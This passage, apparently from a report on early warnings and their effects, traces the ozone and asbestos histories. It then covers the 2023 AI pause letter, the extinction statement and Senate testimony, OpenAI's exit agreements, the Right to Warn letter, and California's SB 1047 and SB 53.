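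The delays could be very long. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, a short delay by comparison. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. It concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses had often been slow or obstructive.

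These histories cannot show how often early warnings are right or how often governments ignore them, because the editors chose cases in which the warnings were right and were ignored. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 100 prove correct. An editor who picks 14 well-documented disasters from those 100 will have a book in which every warning was right. The book would look the same if 900 had been correct. The books also probably leave out warnings that people heeded in time, since those leave fewer victims to write about.

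The editors of the first volume knew this was a problem and asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation or needless scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that it was not real. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

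| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
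| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between". Their count shows that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, including the ozone layer. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because the list includes only warnings that people had complained about, and more than a third of the cases were undecided. False alarms make up one in eight of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms. The fear about the vaccine was unfounded, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the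 cases differently.

False alarms can do harm even if they don't make people ignore the next warning. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It suspended the programme that December, after doctors reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease that appeared to be more common among vaccinated people.

Working out how often warnings prove right would require a list of warnings compiled when people issued them, before anyone knew the outcome. *Application of the Precautionary Principle* mentions a broader study, in which Wiener and colleagues compared how Europe and the United States regulated 100 risks and found that neither was consistently more cautious. Because that study measures how governments behave, it doesn't show how often the people who warn them are right.

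### The verdict at each step

The warning gained wide attention once Molina and Rowland attached a request to it. The boycott and the manufacturers' switch suggest that it also changed beliefs, although a shopper could give up hairspray on suspicion alone. It is less clear that ozone became a public priority, because changing brands is a small sacrifice and concern did not prevent the lull of the early 1980s. The ozone hole made the issue prominent again, and Ochert, in *A warm weather warning*, recalls the line "You have been warned!" from British government advertisements.

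The warning's effect on decisions is clearest in the American aerosol ban, because there was no ozone hole or other visible disaster before 1978 that could explain the ban. The warning was also necessary for the Montreal Protocol, but the scientific assessment, the change in industry's position and probably the ozone hole contributed much to the treaty.

The ozone case has the best evidence so far that harm was reduced. Countries had phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals by 2017, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the chemists had kept silent, but in this case scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFC use had kept growing. They calculate that it would have been severely depleted across the globe by the middle of this century. The EPA estimated that fully implementing the protocol would prevent about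 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone.

Those figures measure the effect of the treaty rather than of the warning. Instruments in Antarctica would have recorded the hole even if Molina and Rowland had never published, and somebody would eventually have looked for the cause. Because of their work, Farman immediately suspected CFCs, diplomats were already negotiating, and American companies knew that they could manage without CFCs in spray cans. Without the warning, long-lived gases would probably have gone on accumulating for years longer. Even so, Farman attributed the prospect of escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

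## The letters and testimony of 2023

In the spring of 2023, some of the people warning about AI ran the companies that were building it, unlike the chemists who warned about CFCs, who did not make or sell them. Others were academics, campaigners and competitors. Within about ten weeks, the public heard from a non-profit that called for a pause, a famous scientist who had left Google, a chief executive who asked Congress to regulate companies like his, and several hundred experts and executives who signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

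### A pause, a licence or a priority

The first open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, imposed by governments if the developers could not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also proposed longer-term measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful models and large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

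The signatories quoted OpenAI's essay on planning for AGI, published a month earlier, which said it might become important "at some point" to get independent review before training new systems. They replied that this point had come.

The letter reached the news on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. Somebody shared the letter before the planned date, and pranksters added false names, so some early press coverage was about people who had never signed.

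Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, did not sign. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google after a decade there, and Hinton explained that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He proposed no particular law, and a few days later he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

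Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. When senators pressed Altman on his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics, according to SecurityWeek. He later said that a regulator should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers.

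Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes Altman's main request, a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety standards. His prepared proposals were looser. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that they mentioned "licensing or registration requirements", along with testing before release and publication of the results. A company that only has to register must tell the government what it is doing, but doesn't have to wait for permission as it would with a licence.

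Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

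| Request | Who made it | Who would have had to act | How anyone could tell that it had been granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories | All leading developers, or governments | The largest training runs would stop |
| A licence | Altman | Congress | An agency could refuse a developer permission |
| A global priority | The Center for AI Safety and its co-signatories | Nobody in particular | There was no agreed test |

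The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, but all three signed the statement on extinction. The statement named no measure they would have to take, which made it easy for competitors, and for scientists who disagreed about policy, to sign together. It also meant that nobody could later accuse a signatory of breaking a promise.

### Waiting for someone else to look worried

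A sentence that asks for nothing specific can still have an effect if people are hiding their fears from one another. A hundred professors might each fear a catastrophe but keep quiet because the others look calm. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

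The idea draws on an experiment that Latane and Darley (1968) reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a wall vent. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, gives the main results. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes. When students sat in groups of three, only one of the eight groups had reported it by then, and only three ever did, even after smoke had filled the room. In another version, each student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and only 10% of the students reported the smoke.

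Part of the difference was that students working alone saw the smoke after about 5 seconds, while in the groups it took more than 20 seconds for anyone to notice it. The rest came from each student looking at the others, seeing no alarm and concluding that there was no emergency, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A 2011 review that pooled more than 105 studies confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found a smaller difference when the need for help was obvious. That matters for AI because the evidence for a future catastrophe is very ambiguous.

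Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but that it works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He thought no advance in AI would do the same, because people could dispute each one, and researchers would believe AGI was distant until they personally knew how to build it. Wilbur Wright had made a similar mistake in 1901, when he told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that people who waited for clear signs would act too late.

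Grace (2021) agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited to be told what to do, and responded quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Grace thought alarms worked partly because they woke people up and partly because someone in authority had decided beforehand that everyone must leave.

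She also pointed out that people had acted on the ozone layer and recombinant DNA without any single moment that convinced everyone. A few people worried in public, others looked into it, and concern grew in steps. On her account, warnings can help gradually, because each one gives the next person something to point to besides their own fear. She suggested that a public warning from someone like Stephen Hawking resembled a fire alarm more than a technical milestone did, because someone else had then taken responsibility for judging the danger.

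The statement of May 2023 was an attempt to make private alarm common knowledge. Grace cited some evidence that the alarm already existed, a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something equally bad. But embarrassment was not everyone's reason for silence. Hinton had held back because he worked for Google. And a developer can be certain that its competitors share its fears and still keep going, because it loses ground if it stops and they don't. Common knowledge helps people who would all stop if the others did, but it does much less for those who gain by continuing after the others stop.

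### No pause

The warnings got plenty of attention. News stories warning about AI multiplied in these months, and by 2026 the pause letter had more than 31,000 signatures. It is harder to tell how the warnings affected beliefs, because public concern rose between the 2022 and 2023 polls for several possible reasons. The issue's salience seems to have stayed low, since few Americans told Rethink Priorities in April 2023, when the pause letter was recent news, that they worried a lot about AI.

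No leading developer announced a pause. On 10 May Google said that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic released a new version of its Claude model in July. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If so, OpenAI, the letter's most prominent target, did for a while roughly what the signatories had asked. But Altman presented this as OpenAI's existing schedule, and nobody outside the company could verify it. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, and it presented its first chatbot in November.

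The institute cited Asilomar as proof that scientists could stop. But many of the people who asked for the 1974 pause were giving up their own experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking others to stop. The institute believed that the laboratories would privately welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to begin one. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, compared the call for a pause to the Franck Report and Szilard's petition. That comparison fits the outcome better, because those warnings also went to people who had strong reasons to continue.

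### What the White House was already doing

The US government had begun work on AI before any of the four warnings. The White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and a federal standards agency issued a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, twelve days before Altman testified. Fortune (2023) attributed that meeting to worries that had spread since ChatGPT's launch, including worries about cheating on homework, falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Several agencies had also promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

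At the White House on 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments that no law enforced. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, guard the files that contain their models, and develop ways of marking AI-made content. Some of this was already existing practice, since OpenAI had described outside testing of GPT-4 in March.

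President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The long order covered discrimination, privacy, workers, immigration and government purchasing as well as safety. The part closest to the spring's warnings dealt with models trained using more than 10^26 calculations, more than any model was known to have needed. A company that trained one had to inform the government and share its safety test results, but it did not need permission. The order was therefore much closer to registration than to a licence, the two options in Altman's written proposals, and it provided some of the tracking that the pause letter's signatories had requested.

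That resemblance does not prove influence, and the best-known account from inside the White House gives other causes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog and had heard a cloned voice. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which added to his worries. This is thin evidence, because an aide talking to reporters on the day of a signing will tend to choose a good story over a list of memoranda. Still, it fits OpenAI's argument that people learn about AI by experiencing it. Work was already under way, so some kind of order on AI would probably have come without the warnings. The rules for the largest models are the part the warnings are most likely to have influenced.

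Senators discussed Altman's licensing proposal at a hearing, but it did not become law. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a law with a licensing body, but Congress passed no such law. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and the beginnings of a proposal after the hearing, but no majority supported the proposal.

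### Britain changes its mind

The British government made the clearest change of direction. On 29 March, the day the pause letter made the news, it published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate law. Earlier that month it had announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million and described its job largely as building Britain's own capability. The taskforce therefore predated the warnings, and its original purpose was mainly industrial.

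The purpose of Britain's AI taskforce then shifted. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned existential threats. When the extinction statement appeared the following week, Sunak said the government was looking at it "very carefully". In early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Later that month he appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had written in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI".

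Sunak's speech on 26 October is the best evidence that the warnings mattered. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full as the view of hundreds of leading experts, and announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He added that people need not lose sleep over the danger. Politicians can use speeches to justify choices they made for other reasons, and Sunak also wanted Britain to have a role in AI after leaving the European Union. But that ambition was just as strong in March, when it led to a white paper that hardly mentioned extinction. The most obvious changes between March and October were the private meetings and public warnings of May.

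At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to keep meeting and to support a scientific report on the risks, which Bengio would lead. The United States announced its own safety institute, and several developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. The declaration was not binding, and the countries did not discuss stopping development. But heads of government had said in public what many researchers had been reluctant to say a year before, roughly as a theory of common knowledge would predict.

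### A late addition in Brussels

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letters. The draft regulated AI by use, with strict duties for areas such as hiring and policing, and barely addressed models that people could use for almost anything. Member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their joint position in early December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch, so they must have started work on the text before the launch. The European Parliament's lead negotiators were circulating their own proposals for such models in mid-March 2023, about a week before the date on the pause letter.

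In April a dozen members who were working on the Act replied to the letter with one of their own. They disagreed with some of the more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they promised rules made for foundation models. Parliament adopted such rules in June. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address, and Sunak quoted it six weeks later.

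In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. In December negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and that those whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train would normally also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. ChatGPT probably did more than the letters to put general-purpose models at the centre of the debate. The warnings may have helped keep the duties in the Act despite opposition from three of the largest member states, although no records have yet shown how much.

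### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after the order was signed. This ended its reporting duty for large models. The next large summit, in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

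Most of the organisations survived the change of tone. The British institute was still testing frontier models in 2026, as was its American counterpart under its new name, and Bengio's group had published two editions of the scientific report. The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Critics of Downs's attention cycle would have expected these institutions to outlast the burst of concern. The executive order ended when the president who signed it left office, but the European law was much harder to undo because 27 countries had negotiated it.

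It is unknown whether any of this reduced harm. The institutes have found weaknesses in models before release and told the developers, who fixed some of them. Nobody has estimated how much damage those weaknesses would have done, or whether the developers would have found them anyway.

### Whose interests the warnings served

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that talk of apocalypse helps AI companies sell, because businesses that hear a product could end the world will assume it can also do routine work such as accounting. The written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) does combine warnings with promotion, and opens by listing OpenAI's products and describing AI's "tremendous possibilities for humanity". But any witness would introduce their employer.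 Nobody has measured whether the warnings brought in customers, and ChatGPT was already growing very fast without them.

A second charge was that the companies wanted rules that would hold back competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulators. A licensing system would favour rich companies because small ones could not afford the lawyers needed to get a licence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave its models away and licensing might have prevented that.

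Altman's request partly answers the concern that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. According to GeekWire, he told the senators that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A threshold that high would spare small companies at first, but any that grew enough to threaten OpenAI would then need a licence that OpenAI already had.

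Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected that such warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. They also objected to how the pause letter used their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. The paper, the first source in the letter's footnotes, was about harms such as bias and misleading text, but the letter cited it to support the idea of powerful "digital minds", which they rejected. They thought the letter shifted responsibility from companies to an imaginary machine. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. Later experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that such warnings distracted individual readers from present harms.

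Hinton wrote that his resignation did not fit Ng's charge of self-interest, because he had left Google to be free to talk about extinction. People have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton's warning counts for a good deal by that standard, although resigning was easier for him than for most people, since he was 75 and had a long career behind him. Chief executives gave up nothing by signing the statement on extinction, and they give up nothing by asking for licensing until somebody drafts the legislation.

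Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the independent signatories. Bengio, Russell and most of the other professors sold no large models and stood to gain nothing from a licensing system. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that the organisation confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter. The professors' signatures show that company publicists did not invent the fear of extinction. They are little evidence of why the executives also signed, since someone can repeat a sincere warning for commercial reasons.

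Records of what the companies asked for in private support neither side completely. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. A week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within two days. Google told the US government that June that it preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, although the head of its AI laboratory had just signed the statement. Fighting the European rules would make little sense if the companies mainly wanted heavy regulation to crush small competitors, or if they mainly feared extinction. It seems more likely that they wanted rules they could accept, preferably ones they had helped to design.

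Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about beating China. Fortune (2025) reports that he stressed the importance of American AI not being "slowed down" by ill-considered rules, and the *Washington Post* reported that he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked for an agency with the power to withhold that approval. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since competition had grown, there was a new president, and senators were asking different questions. But the Senate had never voted on a licensing requirement, and OpenAI never had to show whether it would have accepted one.

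## Warnings from laboratory staff and the state laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

The heads of AI companies lost nothing by asking for regulation in 2023. In 2024 many of the warnings came from current and former employees of these companies, some of whom risked a large part of their savings.

A company can choose which of its test results to publish, but its employees may know about results it kept back or safety rules that managers ignored. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that GPT-4 was deployed in India too early and against OpenAI's own safety procedures. An outsider could not have learned this from the company's published policies. But such claims are hard to check, because confidentiality agreements usually stop staff from sharing the documents. An employee may also see only one team's work, and a colleague on the same team may disagree about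 the danger.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but building a model that might turn out to be dangerous is generally legal. Employees who speak out can lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired as co-head of its ethical AI team, says she was "terrified" that she would never work in technology again. Most of the staff who spoke out in 2024 had far more of their careers ahead of them than Hinton did when he left Google.

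### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and Daniel Kokotajlo in April. Both said they had lost trust that the company would develop AI safely. In mid-May Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to say that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose the company equity they had already earned as part of their pay. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

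According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity.

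OpenAI changed its terms within about a week of Vox's first report. The disclosures by former staff, and the journalists who published them, almost certainly caused the change, since no other event explains it nearly as well. The change made it easier for employees to speak, but it did not make any model safer.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

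The signatories mentioned risks ranging from inequality to human extinction, but they did not ask for a pause or a licence. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems that they have little obligation to share with governments and none to share with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies for four promises:

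| Request | What companies did |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity as punishment for it | OpenAI had largely agreed 12 days earlier. In July, Anthropic said it would not enforce such agreements against people raising safety concerns |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | By 2025 several companies had internal reporting processes, which meet only part of the request |
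| A culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including in public, without revealing trade secrets | OpenAI said its policies already protected employees' right to raise issues, which outsiders can't easily verify |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading company is known to have agreed |

The fourth request was the most demanding for companies. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an anonymous process, if one existed, but companies would still have had to let employees judge when that process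 had failed.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener had already introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and exceeded the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

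The staff letter cannot have inspired the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 2 April, two months before the letter, and the full Senate passed it in May. But the letter reached the people revising the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024) opened its analysis for a hearing on 18 June with three paragraphs from the letter, and said the bill would strengthen the "weak obligations" the signatories complained about.

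That analysis also records Wiener's promise to expand the bill's whistleblower protections. The committee did not list these among its own additions, so they were probably already in the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) confirms that legislators expanded them on the committee's recommendation, which came shortly after the letter and Vox's report. The staff warnings therefore probably strengthened one part of a bill that others had started.

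OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work and stifle American progress. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then judged the bill likely to do more good than harm. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's objections were insincere. They pointed out that the bill mostly required what developers had already promised voluntarily, and that OpenAI had also talked about leaving Europe over the AI Act but stayed.

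In September, 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly backed the bill in a letter, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Of these, 37 still worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 were a small minority of the companies' staff, so the letter shows that some employees disagreed with their employers but not what most employees thought.

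Both sides cited polls. Supporters said that 77% of California voters backed the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, published a poll with 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question included the claims that the bill could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars and might drive companies out of the state. The result therefore reflects that wording more than how Californians would have judged a neutral description. The same post reports that over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office that month, a small number for a state of 39 million people.

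### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

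Senator Scott Wiener replied that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener returned in early 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. The sponsors' case for the whistleblower protections closely followed the Right to Warn letter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes them as arguing that AI researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know of a serious danger, that contracts may stop them from reporting it, and that existing law protects them mainly when they report something illegal. The committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing.

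Newsom's experts reported in June, and in July Wiener expanded the bill broadly as they recommended, adding duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Negotiations with industry then narrowed it again. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that by early September legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

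| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Those with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | The developer sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden | No ban |
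| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labour, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

SB 53 gives staff some real protection. Any employee can report a breach of the law to the state attorney general. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety plan. An employee could therefore report something like the early release of GPT-4 in India if it violated the developer's plan.

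Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is narrower. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These employees may report a catastrophic danger before it hurts anyone, so San Francisco Public Press goes too far in classifying the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. But few of them could confidently estimate whether a new kind of accident would harm 40 people or 60. LawAI also notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though employees can sue for damages, and that the law does not explicitly protect going public. An open letter like the one of June 2024 would therefore have no clear protection.

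### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it into line with SB 53. Leading the Future is a political fund that received millions of dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. San Francisco Public Press reports that Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with language close to California's, but that the sponsors kept stronger provisions on accountability. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, though the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers substantial dangers to public health or safety and does not require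 a threat to 50 people.

The debate reached Illinois in 2026 with SB 315. In California, two bills addressed the auditing that SB 53 had left out. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with the state and meet minimum standards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). It would also have given some protection to auditors' employees who report problems, whereas SB 53 leaves outside evaluators unprotected. Developers have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor when certification helps protect them from lawsuits, so standards for auditors matter even more under a scheme like SB 813.

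### The fight over federal override

Congress could override all these state laws by passing a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Public concern probably made the provision riskier to support, since polls showed large majorities in favour of AI rules, but senators had other reasons to drop it. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, was worried about losing laws that protected children and musicians, not about extinction. State governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected, partly to defend their own powers. Fewer senators felt bound by public concern than the margin of the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the provision's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going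 to fail.

That autumn, supporters of an override tried to add one to the annual defence bill and failed again. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had passed no general override by early October 2026.

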